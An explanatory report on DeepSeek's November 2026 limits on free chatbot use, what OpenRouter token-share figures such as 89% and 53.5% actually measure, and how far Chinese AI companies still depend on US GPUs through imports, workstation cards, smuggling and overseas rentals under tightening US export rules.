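# Chinese AI companies' routes to independence from US GPUs after DeepSeek's November 2026 usage limits

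## What did DeepSeek limit in November 2026, and what did OhmyNews make of it?

In mid-November 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek restricted free use of its chatbot and told users that it was short of computing power. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in 2023, develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text. It became known worldwide in early 2025, when its free app drew a rush of new users. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a model designed to need little computation for each piece of text, and it released an updated version in October. In the week ending 15 November, the day before reports of the restrictions spread, the updated version handled more text than any other model on OpenRouter, a US platform that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

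An AI company's computing power depends mostly on chips, and most of the industry prefers those from Nvidia, a US firm. US export controls require suppliers to have a licence to provide certain chips, chip-making equipment or computing services to Chinese companies. Chinese firms therefore cannot buy all the US hardware they want or count on keeping the access they have. Soon after DeepSeek's limits appeared, the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews published an analysis of four ways Chinese AI companies are reducing their reliance on US chips.

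### What a chatbot runs on

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but GPUs became the usual hardware for AI because it also relies on parallel arithmetic. The wider term "AI accelerator" covers any chip built or used for AI calculation, including Nvidia's GPUs and the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei.

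A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it continues a text. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, though the run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference costs money with every request, so the bill rises as people use the model more. A company with too few chips has to choose between the two, because a chip that is answering users can't train the next model at the same time.

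Companies measure and price this work in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is often part of a word.

Ordinary users reach DeepSeek's models through the free app and website. Developers connect their programs through the API, an interface that charges by the token. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, known as open weights, so any company with suitable hardware can download and run the models without using DeepSeek's chips.

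### The limits

The fullest account came from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai on 16 November. Liu (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*, collected users' complaints from social media. Some had used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. Others could enter only about 40,000 characters at a time, fewer than before. And some could not continue long conversations that they had left idle for a while. In its notice, DeepSeek attributed this to insufficient computing power and suggested that they start a new chat, or export the history and continue in another app.

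DeepSeek blocked idle conversations, but the time limit varied. Some users received a notice that gave seven days, while others lost access after 72 hours. Liu treats this as inconsistency between users. *DeepSeek因算力不足限額使用，免費模式可持續性引關注* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, drew on the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily and described the 72 hours as a tightening of the seven-day rule. Either account could be right, because DeepSeek published no general policy. For the same reason, nobody outside the company can state the daily quota in messages or tokens, and the figure of "under two hours" depends on what a person was doing during that time.

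The limits mainly affected people who use the chatbot to revise academic papers, work through long documents or keep up role-playing conversations for days or weeks. People who ask a few questions a day would hardly have noticed. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, one user said he would gladly pay to keep using the app, and others asked for monthly or annual subscriptions like those rival companies sell. DeepSeek offered no such plan. The November limits did not apply to its API, which has separate rules and billing. A determined user could switch to the API, but would have to set up third-party software and pay by the token.

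As of 17 November, DeepSeek had not said whether it would lift the restrictions. They were still drawing comment on 7 December, when *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026), a Straits Times column, opened with them.

### Why a long conversation costs more to serve

A language model keeps no memory of a chat between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model has to process all of it before it produces the first token of its answer.

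The cost of doing this naively grows quickly. Suppose that each exchange, question and answer together, adds *k* tokens. By the *n*th exchange the conversation is *nk* tokens long, and if the model processes everything afresh each time, the total over the whole chat is

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each exchange is 1,000 tokens, a chat of 50 exchanges contains 50,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 1,275,000 in total. Doubling the length of the chat roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed.

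Companies avoid most of the repetition by caching the intermediate results from earlier turns and computing only what is new. The cached results take up memory, and longer conversations take up more of it. Fast accelerator memory is scarce, so a chip holding a few very long conversations has less room for other people's short ones. Even with the cache, a token at the end of a long chat takes more computation than one at the start, because in the standard design the model relates each new token to every earlier one.

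Idle conversations are awkward because the operator must either keep storing the results for a user who may never return, or delete them and process the entire history again if the user does. This would explain why DeepSeek's block depended on inactivity as well as length, though the company has given no technical reason beyond the shortage. The cap on single inputs also fits this explanation, since a pasted document of several hundred pages arrives all at once with nothing in the cache.

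Long conversations cost DeepSeek more. API developers pay for each token, so their longer conversations also bring in more revenue, but the free app earns nothing. As Sputnik points out, DeepSeek had no price to discourage heavy use of the app, so it could only set hard limits.

### Outages, and how good the evidence of a shortage is

The limits followed several weeks of unreliable service. On 15 October the website, app and API went down for 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to Song (2026), *딥시크 4시간 50분 먹통*, an article for the South Korean site Wikitree. On 7 November the website and API partially failed, and users saw a message saying the server was busy and to try again later. Liu counted at least five partial outages or other faults on DeepSeek's status page between the start of October and mid-November.

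Outages are weak evidence of a chip shortage, because software faults and botched updates also cause them. Liu reports that some in the industry think a lack of computing supply may have caused the October failure, but they are guessing from outside the company. The November notices are stronger evidence because DeepSeek itself said it was turning work away for lack of computing power, whereas its earlier messages had only asked people to retry. That explanation also fits Song's description of the wider market, in which Chinese demand is 5 million AI chips and supply is at most 3.5 million.

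Demand for DeepSeek's models was climbing. In the week of 14 September, V4.1 Flash processed 15.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. In the week of 9 to 15 November, the updated version, labelled 1017, processed 59.2 trillion, nearly four times as many. Growth continued after DeepSeek restricted the app. The total reached 65 trillion the following week (Liu, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*) and 100 trillion in the week of 23 to 29 November, a record for any model on the platform (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*).

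OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that developers want the model, but they provide little evidence of how busy DeepSeek's own machines were, so they can't establish that developers' traffic crowded out the free users. OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, which leaves out the app, the website and every developer who buys directly from DeepSeek. Its total for DeepSeek also includes tokens from models that other companies host from the published weights and run on their own chips.

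### Why the free users?

An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to divide limited computing resources between training, the paid API and free chat. Limiting free chat then looks almost unavoidable, because the API brings in money and training produces the next model, while free chat does neither directly.

Liang's stated priorities are consistent with this. In July 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time, Liang, its founder, spent nearly four hours answering investors' questions. Liang said the long-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability, and not growth in traffic or revenue. The team knew which direction to take and how to train, Liang told them, but lacked computing power. Liang called some of the commercial opportunities on offer "sesame seeds" by comparison. The company's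 record partly supports this account, since it made little effort to keep or charge the users who rushed to it in early 2025. TMTPost's *DeepSeek限额*, a Chinese commentary of 20 November, opened with a joke then going around, in which DeepSeek tells its users to go and play somewhere else and stop holding up AGI training.

Some observers suspected instead that DeepSeek was preparing to charge consumers. A developer had earlier found fairly complete quota-management code in the website's front end, along with a reference to a "Coding Plan". This is suggestive, but rationing a free service also requires quota code, and DeepSeek has not announced any plan to charge. The two explanations could both be true, since a shortage of chips would give the company a reason to start charging users.

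Chinese media reported that DeepSeek completed a second funding round in October, raising 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. Liu notes a market expectation that most of the money will go into computing infrastructure. But money alone may not solve the problem, because DeepSeek can buy accelerators only if someone is able and allowed to sell them. Sputnik blames the shortage partly on export controls, which keep high-end chips out of reach, and partly on Chinese substitutes that are not yet ready to replace them. It gives no figures for either claim, and much of the dispute about China's AI industry is over how much each factor matters.

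### The OhmyNews analysis and the routes away from US chips

OhmyNews is known for publishing work by citizen reporters alongside that of its professional staff. Its analysis describes four ways in which Chinese AI companies are reducing their dependence on US GPUs and cites figures from OpenRouter, including token shares of 89% and 53.5%. These shares measure how much models are used. A popular Chinese model can still run on American chips, so its popularity is not in itself evidence of independence.

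This report groups Chinese companies' approaches to their hardware by what a company changes, a grouping separate from OhmyNews's own list. A company can change its supplier and buy accelerators from Chinese makers such as Huawei. It can design its own chip and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to produce it. It can rewrite its software, most of which was first built for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, to run on other hardware. Or it can change the model so that each token takes less computation and its existing chips serve more people.

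These efforts depend on one another. Huawei accelerators are of little use to a company whose programs run only on Nvidia's, and a company that designs its own chip still needs a foundry able to make it. A more efficient model is the exception. It needs less computing power on any chip, including American ones, so it can ease a shortage like DeepSeek's without making the company less dependent on Nvidia.

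## What do the 89% and 53.5% token shares measure?

The two percentages that OhmyNews cited very probably describe one week's traffic on one platform, OpenRouter. Between 9 and 15 November 2026, Chinese models handled about 89% of the tokens processed by the platform's most-used models, and two DeepSeek models handled a little over half. Because both figures are shares of this short ranking's total, they exclude about a third of OpenRouter's traffic and all traffic elsewhere. They also classify models by the nationality of the company that made them, regardless of which chips the models run on.

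### What OpenRouter counts

Developers can use OpenRouter to switch a program from one company's model to another's by changing little more than the model's name. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the model, called a provider, and counts the tokens. It publishes a weekly ranking of the most-used models, and Chinese business reporters add up the Chinese and US entries to get a total for each country.

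The count leaves out AI companies' own apps, websites and APIs. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) also lists cloud platforms and installations on a customer's own machines among the omissions. A bank that rents a model through its cloud supplier doesn't appear, nor does a hospital running downloaded weights on its own server. Yicai Global therefore warns against reading the figures as global market share.

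The omissions probably bias the ranking as well as lowering its totals. A platform that makes switching easy tends to attract developers who switch, often to whatever is cheapest that month, while a company with a long contract has less reason to use it. The ranking also includes free use. When the Shanghai company MiniMax released M3.1 Flash in October, a free version entered the ranking in third place with 13.7 trillion tokens, according to Song Xinyue's report of 26 October in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra was also in the ranking for a time, so free offers have raised both the Chinese and US totals.

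### Working back to 89% and 53.5%

Neither percentage appears in Liu's report of 23 November for Yicai, but its figures yield both. Liu gives token totals for 16–22 November and the change from the week before, and dividing one by the other recovers the earlier week. In trillions of tokens:

- Chinese models: 111.16 ÷ (1 − 0.0667) ≈ 119.1
- US models: 19.21 ÷ 1.2953 ≈ 14.8
- Chinese share: 119.1 ÷ (119.1 + 14.8) ≈ 89%
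- DeepSeek's two entries: 65 ÷ 1.16 + 15.4 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 56.0 + 15.6 = 71.6
- DeepSeek's share: 71.6 ÷ 133.9 ≈ 53.5%

This is an inference from matching numbers, and OhmyNews may have reached its figures another way. The 89% alone would be weak evidence, because the previous week's totals give the same rounded share, but the 53.5% is more distinctive.

The 53.5% share is also slightly wrong. *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉* (Song Xinyue, 2026) gives totals for 9–15 November directly. Its national figures, 119.1 trillion Chinese tokens and 14.83 trillion US ones, agree with the reconstruction. But it puts the larger DeepSeek entry, V4.1 Flash 1017, at 59.2 trillion, as Liu also did on 16 November, and the smaller one at 15.5 trillion. Together they total 74.7 trillion, or 55.8% of the ranked tokens.

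The gap comes from the 16% growth rate. An increase from 59.2 trillion to 65 trillion is only 10%. A 16% increase fits a starting point of 56 trillion, the total Song Xinyue (2026) gave for 2–8 November in *210万亿Token！全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*. Someone seems to have measured the growth from the wrong week. Two percentage points hardly matter for the argument, but the published growth rates deserve some suspicion. Song Xinyue and Liu both later reported that Tencent's Hy4 flash had grown 47% to 26.6 trillion tokens in its second week, even though Liu had put its first week at 10.2 trillion.

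### A share of what?

The choice of denominator makes a much larger difference. The calculation uses 133.9 trillion tokens, which counts only the handful of models in the ranking. Liu put the whole platform's total that week at 194 trillion. Against that total, the reconstructed shares fall from 89% to about 61% for Chinese models and from 53.5% to about 37% for DeepSeek.

Even 194 trillion is probably too low, because Song Xinyue's total for 9–15 November is 211 trillion. Liu reports a rise of 8.25%, from 194 trillion to 210 trillion. This matches the rise that Song Xinyue's figures imply for 2–8 November, so 194 trillion seems to be the total for the last week of October. Using 211 trillion as the denominator and the direct count for DeepSeek gives shares of about 56% and 35%.

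These lower figures are minimums because they count every token outside the ranking as non-Chinese, though some of those tokens certainly went to Chinese models. About 77 trillion tokens fell outside the ranking, and the reports don't break them down by country. The Chinese share of the platform lies between 56%, if none of those tokens went to Chinese models, and 93%, if all of them did. The 89% figure is within that range, but a ranking of nine or ten models can't show that it is the right estimate for the platform.

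The ratio of Chinese to US tokens also depends on how many models are counted. For 23–29 November, Song Xinyue (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*, counted nine models and found that the Chinese ones had processed 11.9 times as many tokens as the US ones. Liu, reporting on the same week, counted ten and found a ratio of 9.1. The Chinese total was the same in both reports, and the difference came from the tenth model, a US one with about 4.3 trillion tokens.

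### October to December

The table extends the same calculation over two months. The first row comes from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays National Business Daily's count. The last row comes from *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (Liu, 2026). Token totals are in trillions, and the row for 9–15 November uses Song Xinyue's direct figures.

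| Week (2026) | Chinese models in ranking | US models in ranking | Whole platform | Chinese share of ranking | Chinese ranked models' share of platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 | 82% | 50% |
| 19–25 October | 93.54 | 22.47 | 188 | 81% | 50% |
| 2–8 November | 116.18 | 13.98 | 210 | 89% | 55% |
| 9–15 November | 119.10 | 14.83 | 211 | 89% | 56% |
| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | 85% | 53% |
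| 23–29 November | 165.94 | 18.27 | 252 | 90% | 66% |
| 30 November–6 December | 135.43 | 21.26 | 235 | 86% | 58% |

The Chinese lead has lasted more than one week, but it is recent. In the week of 24 November 2025, the whole platform processed 7.18 trillion tokens, and MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

DeepSeek now accounts for much of the lead. Its V4.1 Flash 1017 processed a record 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, more than the other nine ranked models combined. The model's total fell to 85.9 trillion the following week, when DeepSeek's two entries still made up 42.2% of the platform's tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 grew 40% that week, to 9.21 trillion.

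### Requests and money

The gap between Chinese and US makers nearly disappears when usage is measured in requests instead of tokens. Liu reports that in the week to 6 December, four Chinese makers received 43.9% of OpenRouter's text requests and four US makers received 46.9%. DeepSeek still came first with 30.6%, ahead of OpenAI with 21.4% and Google with 17.6%.

The two measures differ because requests vary widely in size. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests that week, averaging roughly 29,000 tokens each, far more than a typical question and answer. Programs that work through a coding task in many steps can send long stretches of text with every request, so a model used for such work rises faster in the token ranking than in the request ranking. DeepSeek's requests appear to be much longer than average, since its two ranked models alone had 42% of the tokens.

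Spending favours the US companies more clearly. Liu doesn't break down total spending by country, so there is no direct comparison with the 89%, but does give OpenRouter's breakdown by task. Software work accounted for 40.2% of spending, data processing for 20.8% and information tasks for 14.7%. Anthropic's Claude models took the largest share in most categories. In code implementation, which made up 16.2% of the platform's spending, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% in the figures Liu published on 23 November. V4.1 Flash 1017 came sixth with 5.2%, while processing almost a third of all tokens on the platform. A week later, non-Chinese models held seven of the top ten places in that category.

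Price explains most of this, because a model's revenue is its tokens multiplied by the average price paid for them. If one group of models processes 90% of the tokens and another processes 10%, the second group earns more once its average price is more than nine times the first group's. DeepSeek's low prices make a gap of that size easy to reach. At launch, V4.1 Flash 1017 cost $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens, and $0.003 per million input tokens that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. At those rates, 100 trillion tokens would cost $15 million if all of them were new input, and $300,000 if all were stored input. The actual bill depends on the mix, including the more expensive output tokens, but a record week of tokens need not bring in much money.

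Low prices also raise the token count, because developers use cheap models for work that they wouldn't pay to have a more expensive model do. *비싼 미국 AI 왜 써?* (Jang, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes companies dividing their work by difficulty, using cheap Chinese open-weight models for some tasks and high-performance US models for others. The pressure to save money can be severe. *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026) cites a report that the consulting firm Accenture told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude.

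Chinese models can still earn high revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked eighth by tokens over the month to 22 November but second in spending on code implementation, with a 10.1% share. A model's size and price may matter more than its origin, and most of the Chinese models near the top of the token ranking are light and cheap.

### Whose chips processed the tokens?

None of these measures shows what hardware the models run on. If a US company hosts a DeepSeek model on Nvidia GPUs in Texas and sells access through OpenRouter, the tokens still count towards the Chinese total. DeepSeek made such hosting easier in October by releasing DeepInfer, an open-source tool for running models. Wright thought the tool could draw more American businesses to Chinese models.

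Foreign hosting may explain little of the top-ranked model's total, though. OpenRouter's page for the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026), listed DeepSeek as the only provider on 17 October, the day of the model's release. Other hosts could have added it later because its weights are public. If none had by mid-November, DeepSeek's own service handled all 59.2 trillion tokens in the week before reports of the usage limits spread, an average of about 98 million a second, though stored input may account for much of it. In that case, the OpenRouter total would be better evidence of pressure on DeepSeek's computing power than it is for a model with many hosts.

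The page gives the price, speed and reliability of DeepSeek's service, but not the hardware behind it. *딥시크·미니맥스 화웨이 어센드로 대형 모델 서비스…시간당 매출은 블랙웰의 37%* (Song Tae-seop, 2026) relays a report from the website Crypto Briefing that DeepSeek and MiniMax were serving real users on Huawei's Ascend chips. It puts hourly revenue at 37% of that from Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia GPUs. The published code it describes is mainly for offline inference, which processes work in batches without a user waiting. This second-hand account is some evidence that Chinese hardware is in use, but it can't establish what fraction of DeepSeek's OpenRouter traffic ran on Ascend.

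Converting a usage share into a hardware share requires knowing each host's share of the model's tokens, *w*, and the fraction of those tokens it ran on Chinese chips, *c*. The share of the model's tokens processed on Chinese hardware is the sum of *w* × *c* over all hosts. On launch day DeepSeek was the only host of V4.1 Flash 1017, so *w* was 1 and the hardware share equaled DeepSeek's *c*. Without a figure for *c*, the hardware share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

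The weekly swings are another reason not to read the ranking as a measure of chips. In Liu's figures, Chinese models' token use rose by 44.5% one week and fell by 18.4% the next. A country's stock of accelerators doesn't change that much from week to week. Token use changed because developers switched models, tried new releases or had more work to do, which made the machines busier or idler.

The count also covers only inference. Even if DeepSeek had answered every OpenRouter request on Huawei chips, it could have trained the model on Nvidia GPUs, and the token totals would not show this.

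## How much do Chinese AI companies still depend on US GPUs?

Chinese AI companies still rely heavily on US GPUs, most of all to train their largest models. Few of them buy Nvidia's best chips and install them in China, because Washington bars sales of the newest ones and Beijing has let in only a small share of an older type that Washington now licenses. Instead, the companies buy weaker Nvidia cards made for workstations and gaming PCs, and rent stronger chips in other countries. Nobody publishes a count of all these chips, and most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources in the press.

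### Export controls since October 2022

The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS released its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, along with controls on chip-making equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

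The 2022 rule applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did AI arithmetic about as quickly as its leading chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. This hinders training, because thousands of chips have to keep sharing results, but engineers can partly work around the slower links.

In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing link speed with "performance density" as its test, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Performance density is roughly a chip's computing performance divided by its area, so a manufacturer can't escape the rule simply by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips. The H800 now needed a licence. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that BIS also began to require a licence for controlled chips sold anywhere in the world to companies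 headquartered in China.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, so it was better suited to inference than to training. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales, but it reversed that decision in July. dig.watch's *China rushes for Nvidia H200, supply talks begin* recounts how Nvidia and its US rival AMD agreed in August to give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China in return for export licences. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and were discouraging companies from buying it.

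In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to ship the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the change into its rules on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

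### What Nvidia can sell, and what has arrived

In *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"*, written for the South Korean site iNews24, Kwon (2026) describes three export regimes for Nvidia's current products. The US government bars sales of the B300, a data-centre chip from the Blackwell generation. The older H200 needs a licence. The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, is slow enough to satisfy the export rules.

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200 GPUs for delivery in 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). But the Chinese government planned to approve only a small number for some of the largest AI companies, Qianer Liu of The Information reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips*. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August 2026,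 but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Nvidia chips were still piling up in Hong Kong three months later. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put the stockpile at about 600,000 chips. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was Beijing's approval. CFi.CN's *英伟达60万AI芯片积压香港 需求旺盛致价格暴涨* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, says several large internet companies had each received permits for about 10,000 H200s. Even if ten companies had such permits, they would cover only about 100,000 chips, a sixth of the stockpile.

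This reluctance is part of a wider policy. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that China would allocate roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. Companies' own purchases are separate from this plan, but those that want government approval for imports have reason to take the plan into account.

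With the H200 held up, buyers turned to the RTX Pro 5500. By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese companies exceeded 6 million. Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Kwon, citing Reuters, says Nvidia told some customers to expect 5–10% of their orders. The outlook was worse in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* implies deliveries of roughly 60,000 cards at $11,400 each. Nvidia planned to send samples in December 2026 and start commercial shipments early in 2027, so the card had not yet eased the shortage.

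Advance orders probably exceed real demand, because customers who expect rationing have good reason to order more than they need. A week before Kwon's article, China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) had put advance orders for the same card at just over 2 million.

Street prices are harder to inflate in this way. CFi.CN reported that dealers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. Few buyers would pay so much for the H200, which Nvidia has already superseded, if Chinese accelerators were a close substitute at near their normal prices.

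Some of the US GPUs in China are contraband. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the Financial Times found $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips on sale there. Smuggling has since become harder. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* cites industry sources who said a crackdown had dried up black-market supply and helped nearly double the price of B300 servers. The size of this trade is unknown, but a full account of China's dependence has to include it.

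### Five million chips wanted, three and a half million supplied

Around the time of DeepSeek's October outage, an estimate circulated that China wants well over 5 million AI chips in 2026 but can get at most 3.5 million. Song Tae-seop, writing for Wikitree, credits it to the Financial Times. The estimate is sometimes attributed to Morgan Stanley, but Song cites the bank for a different figure, a forecast that China would spend $193 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about 21% of the US level.

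The Financial Times expected demand to pass 10 million chips in 2027. (China Money Network's English summary gives the year as 2023, which must be a slip.)

Neither account defines a "chip", so a shortage of 1.5 million chips could be enormous or fairly modest depending on which chips are missing. US regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. An H20 can perform about 296 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 2,400. An H200 can therefore do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as an H20, but each adds one to a simple count of chips.

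It's also unclear whether the supply figure includes Nvidia's products. It contains about 1 million chips made outside China, but Song's figures suggest that not all of these are Nvidia's. Song lists expected 2026 output of 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about 1 million from the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu together, and 300,000 from Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, for a total of 2.9 million. Adding a separate million from abroad would give 3.9 million, which is above the stated ceiling. At least 400,000 of the foreign-made chips must therefore already be in the Chinese companies' totals, presumably as Chinese designs manufactured by foreign foundries.

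Chinese technology companies have bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to fill gaps in their computing power, according to industry insiders quoted by the Financial Times and cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. The purchases include the RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000. Many Chinese companies had rejected the 6000D in 2025 as too expensive for its performance. Nvidia later discontinued it, and its price in China doubled.

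If the 3.5 million excludes these purchases, China added about 4.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia supplied a little over a fifth of them. The gap between supply and demand would shrink from at least 1.5 million chips to at least half a million. This rough figure covers only new chips and leaves out the H200s, smuggled servers, rented chips and anything companies bought in earlier years.

A one-fifth share by number is also a poor guide to the share of the work. Song reports that these cards fall short of Huawei's Ascend 910C in most respects, but they are good enough for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the whole prompt before writing its first token. A company can use them for prefill and keep its better accelerators for the rest. The purchases are good evidence that companies are short of chips of any kind, but weaker evidence about training, because workstation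 cards are poorly suited to it.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. For example, a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys and installs the GPUs, and the Chinese company rents some of them. Its engineers upload their program and training data, start and monitor the training run from Beijing or Hangzhou, and download the parameters when the run ends.

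A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a few hard drives. Once the company has the file, it can run the model in China on any suitable chips it owns. This makes it practical to train models abroad and serve users at home.

Renting US GPUs is expensive but not out of reach. At the end of October 2026, renting one B300 cost $7.72 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, renting 10,000 for 30 days would cost about $56 million, though a large customer would expect a discount.

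The deals are much larger than that. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asian data centres from the US company Oracle, and ByteDance and Alibaba have also been pursuing long leases. Renting also keeps the hardware off a company's books, and The Standard's sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia equipment directly because they fear US sanctions.

For a company short of computing power, a rented GPU is as useful as one it owns, and often better than anything it could buy in China. But the company remains just as dependent on Nvidia, and it also depends on the data centre's operator and on the government that controls exports to the data centre. When the lease ends, the company keeps its model but has no machines to train the next one. Its engineers have also spent another year writing code for Nvidia hardware, so moving to Chinese chips later is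 no easier.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

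The rule controls the hardware, not remote access to it. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for a European customer and then rent them to a Chinese one without a licence.

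"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Tencent's lease of 100,000 GPUs would be more than 100 times the limit even if the chips were no faster than H200s.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among connected sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Completely separate sites would each have their own allowance. A company could perhaps use many small, unconnected sites for inference, since each can answer its own share of requests, but they would help little with a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

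The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters or parent company. Chinese companies have been renting chips in some of these countries.

Existing services continued after 19 November. Data centres already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster questions the scope of this provision and considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The public can comment until 19 January. So in early December, Chinese companies could still be using large overseas clusters, and nobody could tell how many licences BIS would grant.

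In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), three people familiar with the matter said on 12 November that Chinese firms were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules. After the rule appeared, some Asian data centres began approaching US customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19, which is consistent with weaker Chinese demand, although other factors also affect the price.

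Reuters reported in early December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. The shift covers chip purchases and leased computing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move part of 2027 Nvidia budgets* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. The sources are unnamed, and the summary gives no amounts. Nvidia could fill only a small fraction of these companies' orders, so they may have been unable to spend some of this money with Nvidia anyway.

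### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The company usually leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with it told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

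The forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on foreign capacity. If computation took all six months, a doubling to twelve would mean that the company expected to find about half its present computing power in China. If computation took only three of the six months, that part would have to grow to nine, which would mean the company expected to find only a third. Either way, Moonshot apparently thinks it could continue with the computing power available in China, but much more slowly.

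This is an anonymous account of an internal expectation, and Moonshot has a stake in how people judge the controls. The account also describes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences and small rentals.

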